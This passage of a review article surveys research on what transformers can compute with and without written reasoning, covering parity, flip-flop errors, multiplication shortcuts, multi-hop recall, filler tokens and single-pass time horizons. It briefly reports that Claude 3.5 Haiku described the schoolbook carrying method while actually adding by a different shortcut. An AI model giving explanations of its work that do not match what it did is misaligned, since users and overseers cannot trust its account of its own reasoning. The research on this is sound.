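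In one experiment, small four-layer models were trained to find paths through networks with dead ends as well as long and short routes. Some learned to write only the shortest path, while others learned to write a full search, including wrong turns. On networks with five sections, the models that wrote a full search always found a valid path, while those trained on shortest paths never did when they picked the most probable token at each step.

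A random walker would take the shortest path through d sections with probability 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)), since one of three routes is right at the first junction and one of four at each later one. For five sections this is 1 in 768. About 530 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success, and a checker would still have to recognise it. When the researchers sampled many short chains, the success rate followed this kind of calculation.

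Larger models showed a similar pattern. Without written reasoning, three reasoning models of 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, performed at chance on a small network with two sections. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do noticeably better, partly because they first described their general approach. Running extra attempts in parallel helped only after that point, and Mirtaheri and colleagues expect it to be the better use of computation once chains are long enough. The best mix of longer chains and parallel attempts may also differ for other kinds of problem.

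A model can also learn to write longer chains. The researchers took a model trained to write direct paths through three sections and trained it further on its own attempts that passed a check. Over four rounds, the share of valid paths rose from 21 to 92 percent. The chains also got longer, because in some of the successful attempts the model had backed out of a wrong turn.

### Procedures that work only at familiar lengths

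A procedure that works for 30 shuffles in training may fail for 60, even if each step is the same. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked which written procedures a transformer can learn from short examples and then carry out at any length.

Kraus and colleagues use an idealised learner that sees every example up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits. Earlier work showed that this learner finds a solution that extends to longer inputs whenever the task can be described by a certain kind of simple program, which mostly counts symbols and compares the counts. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of encoding position, the written step-by-step procedures that such programs can describe solve only problems in TC0. So although a model with the right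 weights could go beyond TC0 by writing out its steps, this learner is not guaranteed to find a procedure that does so and extends to longer inputs.

The first obstacle is finding the right place in a long text. To write the 417th order, the model has to find the 417th shuffle in a list where many entries look alike. Kraus and colleagues solve this by placing a unique label, or signpost, next to each item. The second obstacle is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. They solve this by recording both the old and the new value at each change. If a value starts at 0 and the text records three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the model can work out from the counts alone that the value is now 1.

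The idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine on inputs of any length if it has both devices and a supply of signposts that grows with the input. The text it writes is only a constant factor longer than the machine's running time plus the length of the input. A real model's finite vocabulary can still supply enough signposts for its context window, since a window of N tokens needs only N/2 of them.

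Kraus and colleagues tested this with six-layer models trained on sequences of up to 30 items. When the task was to decide whether a string has an odd number of ones, a naive written format failed at longer lengths, while a format based on value changes worked up to 60. In the value-change format, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd" for the input 1101. It stops after writing one more word than there are ones, and the last word is the answer. On the five-object shuffles, signposts extended the range to 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved it further. These figures come from the three best training runs for each format, so an ordinary run may do worse.

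Signposts generally helped existing language models too, especially on longer problems. The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on logical formulas and shuffles of length 10 to 30, using plain numbers as signposts and giving five worked examples in each prompt. Without signposts, the models sometimes stopped following the instructions and scored below random guessing. All three models are from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may need less help.

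The theorem doesn't imply that every procedure fails as soon as the input gets longer. Feng and colleagues trained a three-layer model on arithmetic with up to 15 operators, and it still did well with 16 to 18, though that is much less than a doubling. In their survey of barriers to discrete reasoning, Yuan and colleagues conclude that written steps bring only "partial relief" from the limits of the design. This is a fair description of what models reliably learn, but it is too pessimistic about what they could compute with the right weights, since polynomially many steps are enough to solve any problem in P.

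### Does a fixed budget per token make failure certain?

Sikka and Sikka argue that a fixed number of processing steps does limit reliability. They write that a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response" if the prompt contains a task on n items that takes n³ steps or more. For the proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that a computer can solve more problems when it has enough extra time.

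That theorem proves that such problems exist, but not that any of the paper's examples is one. One example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ steps with the schoolbook method. A prompt containing both matrices has at least 2n² tokens. By the paper's estimate, a pass over N tokens with vectors of length d takes N² × d operations. For this prompt, that is at least 4n⁴ × d, which is more than n³ for every n.

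Another example is listing every string of k tokens drawn from a set of n tokens. As k grows, the number of strings, n^k, soon exceeds the number of operations in one pass. But the model gets a new pass for every token it writes, and each string differs from the previous one in a simple way, like the next reading on a mileage counter. Sikka and Sikka also say that a model can't correctly state how many strings there are, but the answer is n^k, which takes only a few multiplications to compute.

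The amount of computation per token is fixed, but the total grows with the length of the text. The Llama model that Sikka and Sikka measured performed about 6.4 billion operations per token. At that rate, writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning adds about 64 trillion operations, nearly 600 times as many as the model performed on the 17-token prompt alone. Sikka and Sikka accept that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". A single model gains in the same way when it reads back its own text.

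The theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because its definition of "hallucinate" includes giving a correct answer without properly carrying out the task. A user can therefore learn little from it about how often the answers are wrong.

Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models only briefly and plan a more rigorous analysis. Their first doubt is that a single reasoning step may be too complex for one pass, which can happen if the model takes large steps. But for any problem in P, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction splits the work into steps small enough for a fixed number of layers to do each one.

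Their second doubt, that models can't write enough tokens, is more justified. They cite a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The shortest solution for k discs has 2^k − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575 moves. A model limited to 100,000 tokens can't list them all, however good its weights are. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound implies more generally that a transformer that writes t tokens can't solve a problem that takes a computer much longer than (t + n)² steps, where n is the input length. The budget argument is sound in this form, although the limit is much higher than for a single pass.

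Language models can't solve some problems no matter how many tokens they write. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses the example of the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so a language model has to "guess or refuse" on some of them. This limit applies to all software, and a response of "I don't know" is not an error.

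### Checking the work

Sikka and Sikka also claim that agents in general can't check each other's work, because checking is often harder than the task itself. They again use the example of the shortest route through 20 cities, and assume the checker has to confirm it by brute force.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. To confirm that a route visits all 20 cities and is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, a checker ticks off the cities and adds up 20 distances. In the graph problem of Mirtaheri and colleagues, a model may search through many dead ends, but a checker only has to follow the finished path and confirm that each link exists. If the task is in P, a second model can also check the answer by solving the task itself in a chain of polynomial length.

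Their claim is more convincing for statements about all possibilities, such as "no shorter route exists" or "this program never crashes". Nobody knows a method that always finds a short proof of such statements. So a model that reviews its own answer within the same token limit may be unable to confirm it, unless it finds a proof for that case that is short enough to write out.

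## Why do models fail on problems their layers could solve?

A model with enough layers to solve a problem can still get it wrong, because training may never find suitable weights, or may find weights that work on almost every input but fail on a few. The theorems about depth and written steps address only what theorists call expressivity, which is whether suitable weights exist. To see which weights training finds and how consistently they work, researchers train models on simple tasks that a few layers can provably solve.

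### Parity is easy to build but hard to learn

One such task is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A threshold circuit of depth three can do this, so parity is in TC0. David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but they couldn't get ordinary training to find that solution. Other researchers found that transformers trained on short strings fail on longer ones. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a stored record, learn parity easily and still work on longer strings.

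Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to how many input bits affect the answer. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no question is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity on 101-bit strings has an average sensitivity of 101. Asking whether most of the bits are ones has an average sensitivity of about 8, because a flip can change the answer only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. Asking whether the first bit is a one has an average sensitivity of 1. Transformers learn the two less sensitive tasks well.

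High sensitivity is a problem for attention because attention computes averages. If it spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 bits, flipping one bit changes the average by only a thousandth but reverses the parity. A transformer can amplify such a small difference through layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the spread of its entries. When the entries are nearly equal, the spread is tiny, so dividing by it makes small differences large. But then a slight change in the model's weights also changes the spread, and the amplification can disappear.

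Hahn and Rofin proved that this fragility is unavoidable. Suppose a model outputs +1 or −1, and we shift all its weights by a small amount in a random direction. Let S be the average squared change in its output. For long enough inputs of n bits,

S ≥ (average sensitivity) / n − ε

where ε shrinks exponentially as the model's vectors get longer. For parity the fraction is 1, however small the shift in the weights. An average squared change of 1 is what we would see if every output fell from ±1 to 0, which tells us nothing about the parity. For the majority question the fraction approaches 0 as n grows, so the theorem predicts no such fragility.

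Weights that compute parity on long strings are therefore surrounded by weights that don't, which makes them hard to find by training in many small steps. When Hahn and Rofin trained models on strings of 4 to 30 bits, S grew with length for parity, but for the less sensitive tasks it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. In training runs on 25 bits, S jumped just as the model's error fell to zero.

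The proof covers encoders, not text-generating models, and concerns inputs that grow without limit. It also describes the parameter settings near a solution, not the path training takes towards it. It therefore gives good reason to expect trouble with parity but doesn't predict the input length at which the trouble starts.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty, so it can help a model even on problems that a single pass could solve in theory. If the model writes the parity of the bits so far after each new bit, every value depends only on the previous value and one more bit. Models trained this way showed little fragility even at lengths of around 300. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) applies the same reasoning to multiplication and finding the median, which are also in TC0 but whose sensitivity grows in proportion to the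 input length.

### Remembering one bit

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested an even simpler ability in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. Each string pairs instructions with bits, as in "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read 0". The bit after "read" must match the bit after the latest "write". A two-layer transformer with the right weights can do this perfectly.

They trained transformers on strings of 256 instructions, about 80 percent of which were "ignore", and also tested them on unusual strings. In the sparse test strings, 98 percent of the instructions were "ignore", so the latest "write" was about 100 instructions back on average, compared with 10 in training. In the dense ones, only 10 percent were "ignore", and the latest "write" was about two instructions back.

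The standard model, with six layers and 19 million parameters, seemed to learn the training strings perfectly but made occasional errors on both unusual kinds of string. The error rate varied a lot between training runs, and even within a single run. A one-layer recurrent network trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

One likely cause is that attention always gives some weight to every position. If the right position scores 5 higher than each of the others, softmax gives it about 148 times the weight of any other position. With 50 other positions it gets 75 percent of the weight, but with 500 it gets only 23 percent. Liu and colleagues also found models whose attention focused sharply on the wrong position, such as an outdated "write" near the start of the string.

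To look for a remedy, the researchers trained 10,625 transformers with different sizes, settings and training methods. Penalising spread-out attention and randomly dropping parts of the input vectors during training both reduced errors, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. Larger models and more training data of the same kind helped much less. Including sparse and dense strings in the training data worked best. With that data, 6 of 25 runs made no errors that the researchers could detect.

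Since the layers were the same, a lack of depth can't have caused the original errors. The training strings had allowed the model to learn a method that was slightly wrong in rare cases. *TRA* (2025), a follow-up, attributes the errors to attention, which uses a single score for both a token's identity and its position. It proposes a modified version of attention. The two explanations are compatible, because a poorly suited mechanism can still work if the training data covers enough cases.

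Liu and colleagues suspect that such glitches cause some of the errors language models make about text they are given. In their tests, language models with around 10 billion parameters made rare errors on a version of the task in ordinary language, and made more as the text got longer. But the researchers didn't establish that the same fault causes errors elsewhere, and they note that this is hard to test without control over a model's training data.

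### Multiplying from familiar fragments

The best-known evidence that language models rely on shortcuts is *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested models of the time on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. Training on full written solutions gave the same result, as did training far beyond the point where accuracy stopped improving. That extended training cost $50,000 for the version without written solutions.

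Dziri and colleagues argue that the models match fragments of a problem to fragments seen in training. To test this, they broke each solution into partial calculations and found that those behind right answers occurred much more often in the training data than those behind wrong answers. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the training data, 82.3 percent of the right answers followed written work with at least one error, so the model must have obtained at least part of those answers in some other way.

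Some digits of a product are easy to guess. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 347 × 26 ends in the same digit as 7 × 6. The first digits of the two numbers usually give a close estimate of the product's first digit. Models learned both patterns, so their wrong answers often began and ended with the correct digits.

The evidence from the fragment counts is only correlational, because the researchers had no access to the models' internal calculations. They also note that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express, so the failures aren't evidence of too few layers. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old.

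Later reviews still cite these results as signs of a lasting barrier. In their survey of barriers to discrete reasoning, Yuan and colleagues add that neural networks are built to compute smooth functions, while exact rules have sudden jumps. For example, 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but adding 1 to that changes every digit. They expect mostly exact answers with rare, large errors, which fits what Liu and colleagues saw. But they wrongly list multi-digit addition among the problems that a fixed number of layers can't solve. Even circuits without majority gates can add at fixed depth.

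### The same layers with different training

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the cause. They trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the eight digits of the answer, starting with the last. The models produced each digit in one pass, without writing any intermediate steps.

To get a digit of the answer, the model has to add up several products and a carry. For 12 × 34, the last digit comes from 2 × 4 = 8. The next comes from 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The first comes from 1 × 3 plus that carry, which makes 4, so the answer is 408. In longer multiplications, the middle digits are the hardest because they combine the most products.

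With ordinary training on problems and answers, a two-layer model got fewer than 1 percent of the products completely right. It got about 81 percent of the individual digits right but never learned most of the middle ones. A 12-layer model did no better.

The researchers then trained the same two-layer design on examples with written steps, removing eight tokens of those steps after each round until only the problem and the answer were left. This model got every test problem right without writing any steps. They trained a third version without written steps, but added a training signal that rewarded tracking the running sum behind each digit, and it reached 99 percent accuracy.

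Two layers were therefore enough, and ten more didn't help when the training was wrong. Bai and colleagues also found that the successful model's first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at different positions, and its second layer collects the ones needed for the next digit. The failed model got stuck with a method that ignored some of the digits it needed. This is strong evidence for one small task. Size may still help in other settings, since another group's model with two billion parameters reached 95 percent.

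*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication looks hard only because we write numbers in a line. If we arrange the products of digits in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters can do the task. But that model repeats a local step many times, so its success is little evidence of what a fixed stack of layers can learn.

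### Two steps in one pass

Researchers can also look for intermediate results inside a pass. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these features influenced one another. They checked the results by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

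When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model used the state as an intermediate result without outputting it. The researchers also found a shortcut that contributed to the answer alongside the two-step route.

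For 36 + 59, the model used two routes in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. This method needs few sequential steps, but it depends on a good estimate, since an estimate of 102 would have led to 105.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add. A user can't tell from such an explanation whether the model used a general method or a shortcut.

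These examples are selected successes. The tracing method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model did. The examples show that a pass can include a two-step chain, but not how often this happens or how long such chains can get.

### Do later layers take new steps?

A model that solves problems by building on intermediate results should need more of its layers for longer problems. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' computations changed.

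Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a large effect on later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected the prediction of the next token, but had little effect on later layers and almost none on computation at later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly uses information already present to fine-tune the probabilities for the next token.

They then compared problems of different difficulty and found that the important work didn't shift to later layers for harder maths problems or for questions that needed more facts in a row. They could also predict the activity in a large model's layers best from layers at the same relative depth in a smaller one, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise describes larger models as repeating the same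 pattern of use over more layers.

This result is consistent with the Dallas example, because two steps can easily fit into the first half of a model, and an average over many layers and prompts can hide a short chain in one prompt. But the result is evidence against the idea that a model automatically uses spare layers when a question takes more steps.

The evidence is mixed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing middle and deep layers badly damages reasoning and text generation, while early layers matter most for retrieving information. A layer's apparent importance also depends on the measure used. Csordás and colleagues used only 20 examples per difficulty level, so they could have missed small shifts.

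Training also affects how models use their layers. In small models trained from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation did use later layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) studied older models given extra training on questions about family relations. When that training preserved their general language ability, the models didn't settle on plausible answers earlier for easier questions, but they did begin combining information in earlier layers. So the fixed use of depth may result partly from training on ordinary text rather than from the models' design.

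### Too few layers or a learned shortcut?

If a model fails because it has too few layers, adding layers should help, and training the same layers differently should not. If it fails because it learned a shortcut, we would expect the reverse. Both explanations predict that accuracy falls on longer problems, so that result can't tell us which one is right.

*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many reasoning steps a model can complete with a given number of layers. Each prompt lists pairs of numbers that form a chain, such as 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4, often in mixed order, and then gives a starting number. The model has to follow the chain from that number for a fixed number of steps. As with the shuffles, a pass can complete more than one step per layer, because each layer can join shorter pieces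 of the chain into longer ones in several places at once.

The number of items a position can know about therefore grows between 2^(L−1) and 3^(L−1) for L layers, depending on the order of the pairs. The number of usable steps is somewhat smaller:

2^(L−1) − 1 ≤ steps ≤ (3^(L−1) − 1) / 2

| Layers | Steps possible in any order | Steps possible in the best order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 13 |
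| 10 | 511 | 9,841 |

These limits follow from simplified rules for how attention moves information, so they don't apply to every transformer. In tests of three-layer models, accuracy was 99.6 percent on three-step problems, 46.1 percent on four-step problems and 25.1 percent on five-step problems, close to the pattern the rules predict. The models also needed vectors large enough to hold the intermediate information. With vectors of 128 numbers instead of 512, accuracy on three-step problems fell to 11.9 percent.

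Tian and colleagues didn't report whether a fourth layer would have fixed the five-step errors, so part of the drop may come from harder training. Merrill and Sabharwal provide better evidence for a real depth limit. In their shuffle experiments, they varied the depth directly and found that extra layers helped much more than extra width.

The clearest evidence for shortcuts is the multiplication experiment, where new training fixed a two-layer model and extra layers didn't. The flip-flop errors are further evidence, since including rare strings in the training data removed most of them. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (2025) describes a case where only the timing of training changed, in models that combine attention with a recurrent network. When researchers trained both parts together, the attention part let the model learn shortcuts,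 and training that part later prevented this.

Models often start to fail when inputs grow longer than their training examples. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that models tracked shuffled objects perfectly up to about the length they had trained on and then got sharply worse. Some could still tell whether the number of swaps was even or odd after they could no longer track the exact order. If depth alone set the limit, the length at which models fail would depend on the number of layers, not on the training data.

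*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) offers one possible reason. Transformers in its experiments learned a separate solution for each input length, and training on one length helped little with others or even hurt. Recurrent networks reused what they had learned across lengths and needed much less data. Learning each length separately was a problem for transformers even when the test lengths matched the training lengths. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that repeating a step improved performance on longer inputs much more than enlarging a fixed-depth transformer did, but only when the operations and their positions were represented in a suitable way.

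Nobody has run equally controlled tests on the errors that users see in commercial models, because outsiders can't retrain these models or change their depth. Under the rules of Tian and colleagues, 64 layers would allow more than 10¹⁸ steps, though the width of the vectors would limit the model long before that. A wrong answer to a question with three or four steps is therefore more likely to come from missing knowledge or a learned shortcut than from too few layers. But if Csordás and colleagues are right that models don't use more of their layers for longer problems, a model may have learned to chain together far fewer steps than its layers allow.

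## How much can current models work out before writing anything?

Researchers test how much a commercial model has learned to do without written steps by making it answer immediately, then comparing its score with the one it gets when it can reason in text first. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested 21 models this way for *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025).

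### Competition maths without any working

Greenblatt used two sets of problems. The first has 3,000 computer-generated arithmetic expressions, each with five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99. The second has 907 mostly easy competition problems. About 600 are from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and most of the rest are from Hungarian high school contests. He avoided better-known contests because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to have memorised the answers to their past problems. It answered 80 to 90 percent of them immediately and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones.

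The prompt told the model to give only a number and included ten example problems with answers but no working. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue with the number. The results are single-pass answers, meaning that the model writes no reasoning before them, although a long number can take more than one token and therefore more than one pass.

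Opus 4.5 solved 45.2 percent of the competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 90.6 percent when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Greenblatt thinks more than 2 percent of the answer key is probably wrong, which would keep even a model that solved every problem from scoring 100 percent.

After seeing the question five times, Opus 4.5 correctly answered, without writing any steps, that there are 105 ways (7 × 5 × 3 × 1) to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Under the same conditions, it failed to count correctly the eight three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. A model could check the nine possible first digits in parallel and then count the hits, so a lack of layers is unlikely to have caused that error.

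### Three and a half minutes of human work

A score of 45 percent depends on how hard the problems are. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, also from December 2025, Greenblatt therefore converted the scores into human working time. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.)

He used a method from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the organisation's own test suite, which has about 230 tasks. METR measured or estimated how long each task takes a person, and each model typically makes eight attempts, which count as a pass or a fail. A researcher can then fit a curve to the results:

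p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^a)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, a sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Greenblatt estimates that Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes when it answers immediately, and he finds that this horizon has doubled about every nine months across models.

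The human times are the weak point, because he didn't measure any. He asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, a US competition for strong high school students. The estimates looked roughly reasonable to him, though he would prefer real measurements. If every estimate were double the real time, the true horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same. Uneven errors would be a bigger problem. If Opus 4.5 overestimates the time for problems it finds hard, its success will seem to depend on human time more closely than it really does.

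### More room, no more depth

Filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after a problem, give a model extra positions to compute in, as written reasoning does, but they don't carry results back to the first layer. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a post on the theory, therefore compares adding filler to making the layers wider, and written reasoning to adding more layers. Polynomially many filler tokens make the equivalent circuit larger but not deeper, so the model stays within TC0.

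Pfau and colleagues showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that extra width can be useful. According to the post on filler tokens, they trained a model with six attention heads to find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of up to 14 numbers, which contains up to 364 triples. No check depends on another, so the model could spread the checks over a row of dots and pick out the right triple at the end. It learned this only for that problem, and only with hand-tuned training examples. The post's author would have been surprised if ordinary training had produced a general skill of this kind.

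Extra parallel computation can sometimes make up for a lack of layers. Suppose one step produces a digit and the next step depends on that digit. A model with enough room can work out the next step for all ten possible digits while it is still computing the actual one, then keep only the result it needs. A reply to the post adds that a single step may need fewer layers if the model can spread it over many positions. Filler can therefore help with problems that look sequential, as long as the shortest possible chain of steps fits into the model's layers.

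Repeating the question may also help by making the whole problem available when the model processes the second copy. Each position can use only earlier text, so the model processes the start of the first copy without information about what it has to work out.

Greenblatt tested both methods. On the competition problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5 from 45.2 to 51.0 percent, and five copies of the problem raised it to 51.2. Rows of dots and Latin placeholder text worked about as well as numbers. The gains on arithmetic were larger for some models and absent for others:

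| Model | Arithmetic, answered at once | With filler up to 100 | With 10 copies of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nothing measurable on either set of problems. The earliest model to benefit was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. GPT-5.1 was about as new as Opus 4.5 and didn't benefit either, so age isn't the whole explanation. Too much filler can also lower scores. With filler that counted to 1,000, Opus 4.5 scored 55.5 percent on arithmetic, about three points lower than with a count to 100.

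The large drop for Gemini 3 Pro may come from the test method. The same model gained seven points from filler on the competition problems. Greenblatt couldn't switch off its written reasoning. In a later study, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), he counted a Gemini reply as wrong if it came with any reasoning, and he noticed that some amounts of filler made Gemini models reason much more often. If the same thing happened on arithmetic, many of the "wrong" answers were replies disqualified for containing reasoning.

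A reader of the filler study suggested that filler helps only because a longer prompt signals that a correct answer matters. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. The model scored 51.1 percent with filler and the usual explanation of its purpose, 50.4 percent when he left out the explanation, and 51.1 percent when he called the filler numbers distractors. When he promised filler but didn't include it, the model scored 45.8 percent, almost the same as with neither filler nor any mention of it. So the tokens themselves raise the score, at least for this model.

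How the model uses the extra tokens is less clear. Greenblatt first described the effect as very basic "meta-cognition", meaning that the model decides what to think about at each position, but later agreed that he should have qualified this more. He also can't rule out that the tokens help only with arithmetic, which most of the competition problems involve.

### Using one fact to find the next

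To name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Researchers call each recall a hop. Questions like this test sequential work more directly than maths problems do, because the model can't look up the element until it has the number.

A model might still guess the right answer without working through the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may simply associate her name with the United States. They therefore left out questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

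*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) also ruled out memorised answers by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking questions that combined them. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. Both kinds of question take two steps, so the number of layers can't explain the difference. How a model learned a fact seems to affect whether it can use that fact in the middle of a pass.

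Greenblatt used real facts that have little to do with each other, such as ages at death, atomic numbers, award winners and the order in which US states joined the union. He designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent.

| Model | Two facts | Two facts, with filler | Three facts | Three facts, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
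| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

On questions that combined four facts, every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this for Opus 4.5, which got 99.7 percent of the individual facts right and, when it could write out its reasoning, 96.8 percent of the combined questions. The Gemini scores are less certain, and Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated them at just under 10 percent.

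A related test shows how much harder it is to recall facts in sequence than in parallel. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0 percent. A model can recall both numbers at once and then add them. When he asked for the name of the element with that sum as its atomic number, which adds one more recall at the end, the scores fell to 7.3 and 36.0 percent. (The harder questions left out atomic numbers as starting facts, so the two sets don't match exactly.)

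Another result is evidence against the obvious explanation that the pass runs out of layers. Greenblatt put the facts into the prompt as tables, so that the model only had to look up each entry. With the prompt repeated, Opus 4.5 did two and three steps perfectly and four steps correctly more than 75 percent of the time. Its layers can evidently do four dependent steps when the facts are in the prompt.

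A commenter on the filler-token post suggests why recall from memory is harder. If a model stores a fact in particular layers, it can use that fact only when the pass reaches them. To find the birth year of Barack Obama's wife, it has to identify her before it reaches the layers that store her date of birth, because it can't return to them in the same pass. Writing out the steps avoids the problem because the model starts again at the first layer for each new token. This account fits the results, including the two-step chain from Dallas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues traced, but the tests above don't prove it.

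### Does the answer exist before the reasoning is written?

If a model could work out a long solution silently, its hidden states (the vectors its layers produce) should contain the answer before the written reasoning reaches it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a probe, a small additional network, to predict the final answer from the hidden state at each point in the reasoning. They studied Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and a smaller model that they had trained on the tasks.

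One of the 12 tasks was parity, deciding whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. In the smaller model, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 51 percent, about chance, just after the written count had passed the second-to-last digit, and 97 percent after the last digit. Another task was to decide whether two points lie on the same ring of links. The answer became readable only once the text had traced a complete path or ring.

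On common-sense and general knowledge questions, the probe beat chance within the first few tokens. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond at once, so Xu and colleagues describe them as a rough gist rather than the result of finished reasoning. The probes also had trouble predicting how long the reasoning would be, except on tasks where its length follows input length.

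The gist can still be enough to tell when written reasoning is unnecessary. The researchers let Qwen3-32B write five tokens and skipped the rest of its reasoning if the probe was confident at that point. They skipped it on 16.2 percent of the common-sense questions and none of the parity problems, and average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

A probe can find only information stored in a form it can read, so failing to find the answer doesn't prove that the answer isn't there. On parity, however, the models also performed at about chance when they had to answer immediately, which makes a hidden solution unlikely.

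### GPT-6 Astra

Single-pass scores rose sharply in the second half of 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 tests. On 897 competition problems, apparently from Greenblatt's set, Astra got 77 percent right in a single pass, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.5. Counting to 500 added 12 points, bringing Astra to about 89 percent, close to what Opus 4.5 had achieved with thousands of tokens of written reasoning. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of these runs.

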